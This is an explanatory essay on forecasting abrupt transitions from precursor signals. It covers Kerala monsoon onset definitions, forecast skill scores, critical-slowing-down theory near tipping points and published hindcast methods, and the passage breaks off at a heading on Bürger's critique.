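# Forecasting abrupt transitions from precursor signals when few past cases exist

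## Abrupt transitions, precursors and what a forecast must beat

An abrupt transition is a change from one persistent regime to another that happens fast compared with the time a system spends in either. The dry season over southern India gives way to the monsoon within days. A clear lake turns turbid and stays that way for years, an economy goes from growth into recession, and a neural network can go from failing at a task to doing it well in a short part of its training. People who plan around such transitions look for precursors, which are quantities they can measure beforehand and use to forecast when a transition will come or how strong it will be. They usually have few past transitions to learn from, and sometimes none, so a rule that fits the past may fit it by chance.

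The arrival of the southwest monsoon over Kerala, the state at India's southwestern tip, is one of the better documented transitions of this kind. Forecasters have assigned it a date every year for more than a century. It starts the June to September season, when India gets over 70% of its rain, and much of the country's agricultural planning depends on it.

### How the monsoon reaches Kerala

The build-up to the monsoon's onset takes weeks. *The Summer Monsoon Onset Process over South Asia and an Objective Method* (Joseph, Sooraj and Rajan, 2006) averages wind and satellite cloud data from nine years, aligned by onset date. About fifteen days before onset, a mass of deep rain cloud forms near the equator, south of the Arabian Sea. As it grows and drifts north, a low-level jet of wind strengthens, crossing the equator near the East African coast and bending east towards India. Ten days before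 onset, the westerly winds around India's southern tip peak at 6 metres per second and extend to a height of about 3 kilometres. At onset they blow at 10 metres per second and extend above 7 kilometres, with most of that change coming in the last five days.

Rain changes even faster: in the average that Wang, Ding and Joseph computed in *Objective Definition of the Indian Summer Monsoon Onset*, rainfall over the southern tip of India rises from 3 to 9 millimetres a day within two or three days. They also found the jump when they set the onset date by wind alone. That is much better evidence that the shift is real, because lining up years on a date picked for its jump in rain will always produce a jump in the average. Ananthakrishnan and Soman (1988), in *The onset of the southwest monsoon over Kerala*, found the same sharp rise in rain-gauge records from 1901 to 1980. They rejected the then-common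 view that thunderstorm rain builds up through the spring and merges into the monsoon.

Kerala also gets false starts to the monsoon. About 35 days before onset, wind and rain much like the monsoon's can pass over the state and then die away. Joseph and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether this happens every year or only in some years. A forecaster who watches only for monsoon-like weather risks declaring the onset a month early.

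### What counts as onset

Forecasters call the quantity they are trying to predict the predictand. Here it is a date, and fixing the date takes a rule. The official one stands on the India Meteorological Department's *Monsoon* page. After 10 May, the Department declares onset when at least 60% of the available stations on a list of 14 report 2.5 millimetres of rain or more on two consecutive days. That means nine stations if all 14 report. It makes the declaration on the second day, provided that wind and cloud also pass their thresholds:

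- Westerly winds must extend up to the 600 hPa pressure level, a little over 4 kilometres high, across a wide strip of sea west and south of India. Nearer to Kerala they must blow at about 15 to 20 knots (8 to 10 metres per second) in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere.
- Outgoing longwave radiation, the heat that the Earth gives off to space, must fall below 200 watts per square metre off the Kerala coast. Tall rain clouds have cold tops that radiate little, so a low reading indicates deep cloud.

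The 2026 season illustrates the rule. Business Today reported heavy-rain alerts in four districts of Kerala in the last week of May, but the conditions for onset had not been met on 25 May. The India Meteorological Department declared onset on 4 June (*Southwest Monsoon has set in over Kerala, today the 4th June, 2026*, 2026), after two days of widespread rain, with westerlies of 20 to 25 knots extending up to 4.5 kilometres. Two years earlier, the Kerala news site Onmanorama (2024) reported that more than 60% of the stations had passed the rain threshold for over two consecutive days, but the Department had not yet declared onset. Someone who predicts the first heavy rain in Kerala is therefore predicting a different event from the declared onset, and may seem right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the monsoon.

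Pai, Bandgar and colleagues (2020), in *New Normal Dates of Onset/Progress and Withdrawal of Southwest Monsoon over India*, record that the Department relied on rain at seven stations to declare onset until 2005 and adopted the present type of criteria in 2006. Joseph and colleagues call the older dates subjective because forecasters also weighed wind and moisture without fixed thresholds. The century of official dates is therefore a little less uniform than it looks, and only 21 onsets (2006 to 2026) fall under the newer criteria.

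Other reasonable definitions give different dates. Wang and colleagues use the first of seven consecutive days on which the westerly wind over the southern Arabian Sea averages more than 6.2 metres per second. Their dates for 1948–2007 are generally close to the official ones, but differ by 17 days in 2000 and 14 in 2007. For 2002, the official date is 29 May, while Joseph and colleagues' method gives 12 June. A forecast of 10 June would have been off by twelve days under the official definition and by two under theirs. Disagreement this large limits how accurate any forecast can appear, even if its precursors are sound.

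The normal date of onset over Kerala is 1 June. The Department originally derived it from rainfall in 1901–1940, and Pai and colleagues got nearly the same date from data for 1961–2019. The standard deviation of the onset date is a little over 7 days in the official dates and about 9 days in the rain-only series of Ananthakrishnan and Soman. The earliest official date in a hundred years was 11 May 1918, and the latest was 18 June 1972.

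### Baselines and skill

A forecast's lead time is the interval between when it is issued and when the event occurs. If a forecaster correctly announces on 15 May that onset will come on 1 June, the lead time is 17 days. Longer lead times are more useful to farmers but harder to achieve.

It also matters whether the forecaster could have known the outcome. Forecasters issue a real-time forecast before the event, as when the Department announced that the 2026 monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May. They make a hindcast afterwards, using only data available before the event. For example, a researcher today might use measurements up to 15 May 1995 to compute a date for that year's onset. A researcher can make fifty hindcasts in an afternoon, but can also look up what happened in 1995, and that knowledge can influence the choice of precursors or formula even when the input data stop on 15 May.

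Either kind of forecast must be judged against a baseline. The usual one is the climatology forecast, which always gives the long-term average. For Kerala, that is 1 June every year. It needs no measurements or theory. Joseph and colleagues tabulate the official dates for 1948–2003, and a forecast of 1 June would have missed them by only 5.7 days on average.

Skill is the improvement over such a baseline. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists that publishes a guide to scoring forecasts, gives the general formula:

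skill = (score of forecast − score of baseline) / (perfect score − score of baseline)

For an error measure, where a perfect score is zero, the skill score reduces to one minus the ratio of the method's error to the baseline's. A method that misses by 4 days on average, against 5.7 for climatology, has a skill of 1 − 4/5.7, or about 0.3. Zero means no gain over the baseline, and a negative value means that repeating the average would have been more accurate.

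Late in the season, the plain average becomes too easy to beat, because a forecast of 1 June is certainly wrong once that day has passed without an onset. A fairer baseline is conditional climatology, the historical distribution of dates given that the onset has not yet happened. In the 1948–2003 dates, 31 May passed without an onset in 24 of the 56 years, and the median onset in those 24 years was 5 June. A forecaster who predicts 5 June on the evening of 31 May may therefore have added no information to this baseline.

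### Five ways to score a forecast

Correlation measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. It does not measure constant error, so a method that puts every onset exactly ten days late has a correlation of 1 but is useless to anyone who plants by it. Correlation is also undefined for the climatology forecast, which always gives the average date, so correlation alone cannot show whether a method beats that forecast.

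Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, whatever its direction. If three forecasts miss by 2, 3 and 7 days, their mean absolute error is 4 days. It is in the units that users care about, and they can compare it with the 5.7-day error from always forecasting 1 June.

The share of hits is the percentage of forecasts that fall within a set window, for instance four days either side of the true date, so four hits in five years make 80%. The measure is simple to explain, but it is easy to oversell because it depends on the width of the window. Always forecasting 1 June would have been within four days of the true date in 29 of the 56 years from 1948 to 2003, so a share of about 50% at that width shows no skill.

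The Brier score for probability forecasts is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of an onset after 5 June scores 0.09 if it does come that late and 0.49 if it does not. Onset came after 5 June in 11 of those 56 years, and a forecaster who said 20% every year would have scored about 0.16. When events are rare, even a forecast with no information about timing can score very well. For something that happens once in fifty years, a constant forecast of 2% scores about 0.02. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research also warns about this, and the remedy is again to compare with climatology.

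The area under the ROC (relative operating characteristic) curve measures how well a forecaster separates years with an event from years without one. To draw the curve, one gradually lowers the forecast probability needed to trigger an alarm and plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events that set off an alarm. An area of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The area also equals the probability that a randomly chosen year with an event got a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen year without one. With 3 late onsets and 5 normal ones, there are 15 such pairs, and if the late year got the higher forecast probability in 12 of them, the area is 0.8. Halving every forecast probability would leave the area at 0.8, so a forecaster can rank the years well and still give inaccurate probabilities.

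### Three meanings of "few cases"

The Kerala onset happens every year, but few years have good records. Wang and colleagues had 60 years of reconstructed daily winds but only 29 years of satellite measurements of cloud, and Joseph and colleagues had only six years of the satellite sea temperatures they used. A cloud precursor can therefore be tested on about half as many cases as a wind precursor. That is still enough to compute every score above, but the margins of error are wide. For example, a method that lands in its window half the time in the long run has about a 1 in 17 chance of doing so at least 14 times out of 20 by luck.

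Some events have few past cases. The United States, for example, has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. A forecaster can compute scores that include all the quiet months in between, but the hit rate depends only on the recessions, so one more hit or miss changes it by about eight percentage points. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research cautions that skill scores become unstable in small samples and that rarer events need larger samples. Researchers often respond by pooling cases from several places or countries. This helps if the cases are alike, but otherwise the pooled score can hide that the method works in one place and fails in another.

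No one has observed some events in the system concerned, such as a collapse of the present Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Forecasters cannot calculate a hit rate for these events. They can count false alarms if a method has raised an alarm and nothing followed within the stated time, but a method that has never raised an alarm has no track record. Any case for the precursor has to come from theory, simulations or other systems that the forecaster believes to be similar.

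### Three kinds of precursor

How much a shortage of past cases weakens a forecast depends on why forecasters trust the precursor. Some precursors are physical drivers that help cause the transition, such as warm water in the Arabian Sea and the cloud mass that forms south of it. *An investigation into the conditions leading to monsoon onset over Kerala* (2009) proposes another predictor, the total water vapour in the air column, which peaks 35 to 40 days before onset. But the peak nearly coincides with the false start in the rain, so its usefulness depends on whether its date shifts with that of the real onset.

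A known mechanism does not guarantee a usable signal. The monsoon over the South China Sea is part of the same seasonal advance as Kerala's and sets in nine or ten days earlier on average, but Kerala came first in 17 of the 53 years that Joseph and colleagues tabulate. The strengthening of the westerlies in the last five days before onset is an excellent guide, largely because it is part of the Department's definition of onset, but it leaves little time to act.

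A statistical correlate is a quantity that has moved with the predictand in past records, whether or not anyone can explain why. A researcher might notice that April air pressure over a distant part of the ocean tended to be low in years of early monsoon onset, and use it in a forecasting formula. This approach needs many past onsets, because among hundreds of candidate quantities a few will match thirty dates by coincidence. The relation may also lapse as the climate changes. The approach can't be used for an event that no one has observed, because it needs past cases.

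The remaining kind of precursor is a sign that the system is losing stability. As its present state weakens, a system may recover more slowly from small disturbances (critical slowing down), and its fluctuations then grow. Stolbova, Surovyatkina and colleagues (2016), in *Tipping elements of the Indian monsoon*, applied this idea to monsoon timing, using fluctuations in air temperature in particular regions as a precursor of both onset and withdrawal. Because the signal comes from the system's behaviour before the shift, a forecaster with few past cases could in principle use it without having seen the same system shift before. That works only if the system loses stability gradually before the transition and the record is long and clean enough to show it.

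## Theory: when a system gives warning before it shifts

The argument for watching a system's fluctuations starts from a simple mathematical model called the saddle-node bifurcation. A bifurcation is a value of some slowly changing condition at which a system's steady states appear, vanish or change stability. At a saddle-node (or fold), a stable state and an unstable one merge and vanish, and the system must move to another regime. Climate scientists call such an event a tipping point. Researchers have reported warning signals in observations of the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the South American monsoon. Lohmann (2026) notes in *Predicting tipping points* that these studies all assume a saddle-node.

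### Why recovery slows

A simple equation with this behaviour is

dX = −(X² + μ)dt + σdW

X is the state of the system and μ is the slowly changing condition. In a lake, for example, X could be the clarity of the water and μ the nutrients running into it, each measured from a suitable zero. The last term adds random kicks, and σ sets their size.

Without the kicks, X changes at the rate −(X² + μ). When μ is negative, this rate is zero at two steady states, X = √(−μ) and X = −√(−μ). With μ = −0.25, they are 0.5 and −0.5. The rate is negative just above 0.5 and positive just below it, so X returns to 0.5 and this state is stable. The state at −0.5 is unstable. If a push takes X below it, X keeps falling, which represents the shift to another regime. As μ rises towards zero, the two states move closer together, and once μ is positive there is no steady state.

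To find how fast X recovers from a small push y, write X = √(−μ) + y and put this into the equation. The constant terms cancel, leaving

dy/dt = −2√(−μ)·y − y²

For a small push, y² is negligible, so the deviation shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. This gives y(t) = y(0)·e^(−λt), where λ = 2√(−μ) is the recovery rate. As μ approaches zero, so does λ, and this loss of recovery speed is called critical slowing down.

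With the kicks put back, suppose we measure X at regular intervals Δt. Between two measurements, the old deviation shrinks by the factor α = e^(−λΔt), and new kicks add a random amount. The factor α is also the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system*, derive the variance from the same step. The new kicks are independent of the old deviation, so the variance after a step is α² times the variance before it, plus the variance s² that the kicks add. Once the variance is constant, it equals s²/(1 − α²). For very short intervals this becomes σ²/(2λ).

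| Recovery rate λ | Condition μ | Time for a push to halve | Autocorrelation (Δt = 1) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.5σ² |
| 0.5 | −0.0625 | 1.4 | 0.61 | σ² |
| 0.2 | −0.01 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 2.5σ² |

As λ falls from 1 to 0.2, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.82 and the variance grows fivefold. These two increases are the standard early-warning signals.

A forecaster must estimate λ from measurements alone. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (Thompson and Sieber, 2010) describes the usual procedure. The analyst subtracts the slow trend from the record, estimates α in a sliding window, and converts the result with λ = −ln(α)/Δt. This requires μ to drift much more slowly than X recovers, and everything else in the system to settle much faster than X. The method always breaks down very close to the bifurcation, because λ goes to zero while μ keeps drifting.

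The variance can also rise without any loss of stability. If the kicks become stronger, so that σ² grows fivefold, the variance grows fivefold too. Stronger kicks would not change the autocorrelation, but more persistent kicks would raise it, for instance if spells of weather lasted longer. A rise in both is therefore better evidence of lost stability than a rise in either alone, though still not proof.

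### Extrapolating a date

Squaring the recovery rate gives λ² = −4μ. If μ rises by the same amount every year, λ² falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the bifurcation. An analyst can fit a line to past estimates of λ² and read off when it reaches zero. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) use this extrapolation in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*.

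Suppose that λ is 1 per year in year 0 and 0.8 per year in year 30. Then λ² falls from 1 to 0.64, or 0.012 a year, and a straight line through the two values of λ² reaches zero in year 83. If the second λ is really 0.7, the line reaches zero 24 years earlier, in about year 59. If it is really 0.9, the line reaches zero 75 years later, in about year 158.

An error of only 0.1 in the recovery rate λ would be a good result. By the usual large-sample formula, the standard error of λ estimated from T years of data is about √(2λ/T). For λ = 0.8 and 30 years, that is 0.23. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 160 years of data with a constant λ. Measuring more often within the same 30 years hardly helps, because precision depends on how many recoveries the record contains. An estimate one standard error above 0.8 would be 1.03, which would mean the system had become slightly more stable and there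 was no date to forecast.

Thompson and Sieber found similarly lopsided uncertainty when they applied their version of the method to Antarctic ice-core temperatures from the period before the end of the last ice age. Their distribution of possible dates had a long tail towards later dates. The average date was sensitive to small changes in the method, but the median was fairly robust.

The forecast date depends on the choice of curve as well as the measurements. In the example, drawing the straight line through λ instead of λ² gives year 150, and drawing it through the yearly autocorrelation gives about year 233. Thompson and Sieber extrapolated the autocorrelation in a straight line for the ice-core record and for a simulated climate, and both shifts came earlier than the line indicated.

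The square-root relation between λ and μ holds only near the bifurcation. Lohmann makes this point in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025), noting that data from a simple ocean model give too early a date for the transition. A long record may include years in which the relation did not hold, but fitting the line only to recent years leaves less data and a larger standard error.

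Ashwin and colleagues show two more ways the extrapolation can fail. First, the forcing may not keep moving in one direction, so the past trend in μ may not predict the future one. Second, the process that recovers most slowly today may not be the one that loses stability. The analyst then tracks a steady λ while a different recovery rate, still too fast to show in the record, falls toward zero. They warn that even a very good fit over a long period does not guarantee that the trend will continue to the tipping point.

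They also simulate a slow system that pushes a faster one, as a melting ice sheet might push an ocean current. Once the slow system tips, conditions for the fast one change much faster than any earlier trend suggested. Warning of the second shift may then come only once the first is under way.

Because distant dates are so uncertain, it is easier to defend a forecast of whether a system will tip within a stated time, such as the next 20 years, than a forecast of exactly when it will tip. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, argue that no one can measure the skill of a warning without such a time limit. With one, a forecaster can count hits and false alarms and draw a ROC curve. Ashwin and colleagues did this for simulated systems, half of which tipped, and found that the extrapolation can have good skill when the forcing moves steadily in one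 direction through a saddle-node. But they could run the simulation a thousand times, which is impossible with a real system such as the Greenland ice sheet.

### Transitions that come early, late or without a signal

Even a correct date for the bifurcation does not give the date of the transition, because random kicks can carry X past the unstable state while the stable one still exists. To do so, they must overcome a barrier, which physicists picture as a ridge between two valleys. Its height in this model is λ³/6, so halving λ cuts it to an eighth. The risk of escape therefore grows quickly as λ falls. With σ = 0.05, a standard formula for escape over a barrier gives a chance of escape per unit of time of about 1 in 80,000 when λ is 0.4 and about 1 in 800 when λ is 0.3.

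In *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime*, Ritchie and Sieber (2018) computed an example with much stronger random kicks, in which λ fell from 2 to 1 and the system never reached the bifurcation. It still had about an 80% chance of tipping. Variance and autocorrelation both rose beforehand, giving a real warning, but an extrapolated tipping date would have been too late. In Thompson and Sieber's ice-core analysis, the median escape date was 11,000 years before the median bifurcation date.

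Fast forcing can delay the warning. Lohmann simulated the saddle-node system 10,000 times with weak noise, raising μ from −1 to 1 in 15 units of time, so that the system passed the bifurcation halfway through. Averaged over all the runs, autocorrelation approached 1 and variance rose sharply only just before X left its original state permanently, long after the bifurcation. When Lohmann estimated the signals from single runs, as a forecaster must with real data, the increases were far smaller, and they shrank further when he also had to estimate and remove the trend. Under such rapid forcing, the signal may arrive too late for stopping the forcing to keep the system in its original state.

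Those cases still involve a bifurcation. In a purely noise-induced transition, μ does not change. The recovery rate therefore stays the same, and variance and autocorrelation stay flat until an unusually large run of random disturbances pushes the system into another state. Fan and colleagues describe such transitions as fundamentally unpredictable. A forecaster can at best estimate how likely one is in any given year.

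In a rate-induced transition, the stable state still exists but moves faster than the system can follow. Ritchie and Sieber give an example in which the stable and unstable states shift sideways together by three units. The recovery rate is 2 at every fixed position, so an analyst who examined the system one position at a time would find no loss of stability. X keeps up with a slow shift, but above a critical speed it falls behind, ends up on the wrong side of the unstable state and never returns. When Ritchie and Sieber added kicks to a slower shift, variance and autocorrelation rose, but late. The variance peaked after the danger was greatest, and the autocorrelation was still rising as the danger receded.

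Conditions can also cross a bifurcation and return quickly enough for the system to recover, which Du Plessis and colleagues call a safe overshoot. In that case, warning of a transition would be a false alarm even if the forecaster had predicted the timing of the bifurcation exactly.

### What slowing down does not identify

The forecast date also depends on the type of bifurcation. In several simple models of the Atlantic circulation, the present state loses stability through a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, in which an unstable cycle shrinks onto the stable state. Lohmann points out that the recovery rate then falls linearly with the control parameter instead of following a square root. The two readings in the earlier example would then put the transition at year 150 instead of year 83, and two readings are not enough to tell which case applies.

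Slowing down also precedes changes that are not abrupt. Take the equation dx/dt = μx − x³. While μ is negative, x = 0 is stable and its recovery rate is −μ, which falls to zero as μ rises to zero, just as the recovery rate does near a saddle-node. But once μ is positive, the stable states are x = ±√μ, which move gradually away from zero as μ increases. A forecaster with data only from before μ reached zero would find rising variance and autocorrelation, and could wrongly predict a collapse.

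Some systems show the opposite signature before an abrupt shift. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe systems whose basin of attraction, the range of states that lead back to the stable one, becomes narrower and steeper. The system then recovers faster from small disturbances, so variance and autocorrelation fall, but a shift becomes more likely because the edge of the basin is closer. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, had already concluded from a literature review that some regime shifts happen without slowing down, and that slowing down is not always followed by a regime shift.

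Even if an analyst correctly detects slowing down before an abrupt shift, the signal does not identify where the system will go. Lohmann reports that simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have produced four alternative stable states, including some in which only the northern or only the southern part has collapsed. A loss of stability might therefore precede the collapse of the whole ice sheet or of one part of it. The present state may also have had a threshold in the past, for instance in a colder climate. Recovery would then have become faster as the system moved away from that threshold and slower later, and analysts would not know which year to start fitting the trend from.

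### Forecasting without a past case

Lohmann considers these difficulties more serious for human-caused climate tipping than for other hard forecasting problems. Earthquakes and market crashes are also difficult to predict, but forecasters can test methods on past cases. He calls tipping under human-caused warming a "zero-shot" prediction problem because the method has to work the first time. He concludes that a very strong theoretical basis should come first.

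Ancient climates are a partial substitute. Fan and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate changes of the distant past. This result is encouraging, but it is little help in judging the risk of false alarms, because the researchers picked periods they knew had ended in a shift (an instance of the prosecutor's fallacy). Lohmann would rather use recent, small-scale cases with direct measurements, such as changes in how deep water mixes in the Greenland Sea, than geological records whose accuracy varies over time.

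His central criticism is that early-warning signals lead to a "catch-22". They are appealing because they should work without a realistic model of the system. But variance can rise for many reasons, so the analyst first has to show that the rise reflects slowing down. Even then, a generic signal doesn't show whether the coming change is major or minor, and finding out requires a detailed model. If the analyst can't show slowing down, they can test another measured quantity, but each further attempt makes a chance result more likely.

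This objection seems right when the signal is used alone. It is weaker when the signal is combined with other evidence, an approach Lohmann accepts. He recommends choosing in advance a quantity that realistic models and known feedbacks link to the transition, and then checking whether observations of it show the signal. This method requires a model, but it gives a forecaster much better reason to believe the result. The extrapolation example suggests that even this method would usually leave a range of many decades for the date of the transition.

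### Does the yearly monsoon onset fit?

Climate scientists list the Indian monsoon among the systems that could tip, but they are referring to a permanent shutdown of the summer monsoon rather than its yearly arrival. Ritchie and Sieber study a model of such a shutdown. Warm land draws in moist wind from the ocean, the moisture falls as rain, and the heat released by condensation warms the air over land and strengthens the wind. If India reflects more sunlight, for example because of air pollution, this feedback weakens until the wet state disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation. In their illustration, reflectivity rises steadily and reaches the bifurcation after about 98 years, yet half of the simulated monsoons have failed by about year 40. Variance and autocorrelation rise on the way to the bifurcation, as the theory predicts.

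The yearly onset only partly resembles this. Between March and June the sun heats the land more and more, which gives a steady trend in one direction, and the same feedback could in principle give the atmosphere a dry and a wet state to jump between. But the theory is about a steady state that changes slowly, and a seasonal cycle is in effect a periodic base state, which Du Plessis and colleagues list among the ways the theory's assumptions can fail. The ocean and the soil also respond over weeks or months, hardly faster than the season itself. The sharp jump in rain doesn't prove a loss of stability, because a fast response to a threshold in wind or moisture can look the same.

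The record within one season is also short. Suppose disturbances over India die away in about five days, a recovery rate of 0.2 per day. With 92 days of data, the standard error of the estimated rate would be about 0.07, a third of its value, so a forecaster could hardly detect a decline in the rate within a single spring. Averaging over 50 springs would cut that error by a factor of seven and show how an average season approaches onset, but the forecaster needs to know whether this year's onset will be early or late.

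The general theory therefore gives little support for forecasting monsoon onset, much less than the monsoon's status as a tipping element might suggest. But onset happens every year, so a forecaster can compare the dates predicted by the method of Stolbova and colleagues with decades of actual onsets. The method borrows the idea of growing fluctuations from the theory, but the case for it depends on that comparison.

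## Hindcasts: monsoon onset and rainfall from antecedent indices

Most rules for forecasting the monsoon's onset start from an antecedent index, a precursor reduced to one number per year, such as the average April temperature over central India. The researcher estimates how the onset date varied with the index in past years, then uses that relation to compute hindcasts.

### Forecasts from one or two indices

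Land temperature is an obvious candidate because warm land helps draw in moist air from the ocean. Rajeevan and Dubey (1995), in *Long-range prediction of monsoon onset over Kerala*, found that, from 1961 to 1993, central India was 3.5 °C warmer in April when the monsoon came early. Heavy winter snow over Europe and Asia tended to precede a late onset, presumably because snow reflects sunlight and its meltwater keeps the ground cool. They fitted an equation to both indices, with a root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) of 4.6 days. This is smaller than the onset date's standard deviation of about 7 days, which suggests a useful gain, but it is the error of the fitted relation, and errors in new years are usually larger.

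Another index is the date of the false start, a spell of monsoon-like rain that can pass over Kerala in April or early May. Ramesh Kumar (2004), in *Forecasting of onset of southwest monsoon over Kerala coast using satellite data*, dated it by the wettest five-day period between 1 April and 10 May, which came about 30 days before onset. He fitted a line to the years 1979–1998, with a standard error of four days, and got encouraging results for 1999, 2000 and 2001. Three years are a weak test, because forecasting 1 June every year gets within four days about half the time and would therefore succeed three years running about one time in eight.

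*A novel approach to predict the onset of South West Monsoon* puts the rainfall peak about 40 days before onset and reports a correlation of 0.59 between the two dates. The peak date is therefore informative, but a linear relation with it accounts for only about 35% of the variance in onset date (0.59 squared).

### Principal component regression for Kerala

Pai and Nair (2009) combined several indices in the model behind the India Meteorological Department's official onset forecasts. Bürger (2019), in *Artificial skill in monsoon onset prediction*, describes how they built and tested it:

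1. They dated every onset from 1975 to 2007 by the type of criteria that the Department adopted in 2006.
2. They drew maps of the correlation between onset date and earlier weather or sea conditions in 1975–2000, and picked out promising regions. This is predictor screening. They kept nine predictors from an unknown number of candidates.
3. They reduced each predictor to one value per year, an average over its region and a fixed period. Forecasts for issue on 30 April used the second half of April, and later forecasts used the first half of May.
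4. To hindcast a year, they combined the predictors into a few components and regressed onset date on them over the preceding 22 years. For 1997, that meant 1975–1996.
5. They put the year's own values into the equation to get a date, and repeated this for each year up to 2007.

The India Meteorological Department lists six predictors for its operational version of the model. A positive correlation means that a higher value tends to precede a later onset. The list doesn't include physical reasons, so those in the last column are only plausible interpretations.

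| Predictor | When measured | Correlation with onset date, 1975–2000 | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea surface temperature, south-eastern Indian Ocean | January | 0.41 | Warm water south of the equator may keep rain cloud there longer |
| Minimum air temperature at six stations, mainly in north-western India | 16 April to 15 May | −0.63 | Warmer land draws in ocean air sooner |
| Westerly wind near the surface, equatorial southern Indian Ocean | 1–15 May | 0.52 | Weaker easterly trade winds may send less air across the equator |
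| Outgoing longwave radiation over Indochina | 1–15 May | 0.43 | High values mean little deep cloud, so the rains are late there too |
| Outgoing longwave radiation over the south-western Pacific | 1–15 May | −0.54 | None obvious |
| Date of the pre-monsoon rainfall peak, southern India | Spring | 0.65 | The false start and the onset may belong to one slow cycle of tropical cloud |

Several of these predictors are probably correlated, since a late seasonal shift of wind and cloud would affect more than one. This makes it hard to separate their effects with ordinary regression, and with 22 years of data, adding or removing one year can change the coefficients a lot.

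Principal component analysis replaces the predictors with combinations that are uncorrelated with one another. The analyst first puts the predictors on a common scale, by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The first component, P₁, is the weighted sum that varies most from year to year, with weights whose squares add up to one. The second, P₂, varies most among the sums uncorrelated with P₁, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few and fits

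onset date = a + b₁P₁ + b₂P₂ + b₃P₃

The Department keeps three components, which account for about 79% of the variation in its six predictors. The equation then has four coefficients instead of seven.

For example, with two predictors, let z₁ be the scaled date of the rainfall peak and z₂ the scaled equatorial wind, and suppose the correlation between them is 0.6. The components are P₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and P₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4, so P₁ accounts for 80% of the variation. With the correlations in the table and a standard deviation of 7 days for onset, the regression gives a delay of 3.6 days per unit of P₁. In a year when both predictors are one standard deviation above average, P₁ is 1.41 and the forecast is 6 June, five days later than normal.

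Principal component analysis ranks components without using onset dates, so dropping the low-ranked ones may discard one that matters for the forecast. For example, if the peak is one standard deviation late but the wind is one standard deviation below average, P₁ is zero, and a forecaster who kept only P₁ would predict the normal date. The regression with both components would predict onset about two days later than normal.

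Pai and Nair reported a correlation of r = 0.78 between hindcast and actual onset dates, both for forecasts made on 30 April and for those made in mid-May. If a forecaster removes any constant error and scales the forecasts correctly, the root mean square error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the onset dates. That factor is 0.63 here, so a standard deviation of 7 days would give an error of 4.4 days.

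The regression step used only earlier years, as a real forecast would, but the choice of predictors did not. Bürger points out that the predictors were screened on 1975–2000 and tested on 1997–2007, so four of the eleven test years were also used to choose them. This overlap produces artificial skill, which disappears in new years. He adds that weather in the region tends to carry over from one year to the next, which makes even the later test years less independent.

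It is hard to say how much this matters. In his abstract, Bürger calls the 0.78 "likely" inflated, but in his conclusion he says that the overlap is small enough to leave the skill roughly as reported. Only seven test years lie wholly outside the screening period, which is too few to settle the question.

### The tipping-element method

Stolbova and colleagues forecast the monsoon's arrival over the Eastern Ghats, a range of hills near India's east coast, where it arrives on 10 June on average. They looked for places where the air temperature fluctuates more and more as onset approaches, using reanalyses (reconstructions of past weather that combine measurements with a model) on a grid of 225 points over South Asia. They lined up the years 1958–2001 by onset date and compared the temperature variance three weeks, one week and one day beforehand. The variance grew most over the Eastern Ghats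 and northern Pakistan, which they call tipping elements of the monsoon.

In spring the Eastern Ghats are the hotter of the two. Their temperature levels off in late May and drops abruptly when the monsoon arrives, while northern Pakistan keeps warming. On average the two temperatures meet at about the onset date. It is difficult to predict the sudden drop, so Stolbova and colleagues predict the steady rise instead. On 5 May they fit a straight line to the spring temperatures in northern Pakistan and extend it to a threshold, the temperature at which the two regions' average curves met in the previous 14 years:

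days until onset = (threshold − temperature now) / warming per day

Suppose northern Pakistan is at 28 °C and warming by 0.2 °C a day, and the threshold is 35 °C. The forecast is then for 35 days later, on 9 June. If the true warming rate is 0.18 °C a day, the temperature reaches the threshold four days after that. If the temperature fluctuates too much to show a clear trend that year, the method can use the average trend of the previous 14 years, but this makes the forecast less specific to the year.

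The method uses the theory of lost stability only to choose the regions. The forecast itself extends a temperature trend and does not use variance, autocorrelation or recovery measured in the current spring. Even a good forecasting record would therefore be weak evidence that monsoon onset is a bifurcation.

Stolbova and colleagues count a forecast as successful if it falls within 7 days of the actual onset. By that measure, the method succeeded in 73% of the years from 1965 to 2015, and a version based on humidity in 67%. They claim to forecast two weeks earlier than existing methods, but not more accurately. The Department publishes its date for Kerala on 15 May, about 17 days before the average onset, while their forecast for the Eastern Ghats comes 35 days ahead. About half of that gain comes from the choice of target, since the monsoon reaches the Eastern Ghats nine days later than Kerala.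 The Pai and Nair model also had hindcasts for issue on 30 April, with the same reported correlation as its later hindcasts.

The method succeeded in 59% of El Niño years, when the Pacific is in its warm phase, against 76% of neutral years. Stolbova and colleagues tried learning the threshold and trend only from earlier years of the same phase, but this did not help in El Niño years. In the opposite phase, La Niña, the temperature forecasts succeeded in five of six years (83%), though a high success rate over so few years could easily be luck.

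On 25 July of each year, more than two months ahead, they also forecast the monsoon's withdrawal, and they were within ten days of the actual date in 84% of years. The figure rises to 93% without 2010–2014, when they suspect the monsoon itself had changed, but a forecaster in 2009 could not have known to exclude those years.

### Bürger's critique

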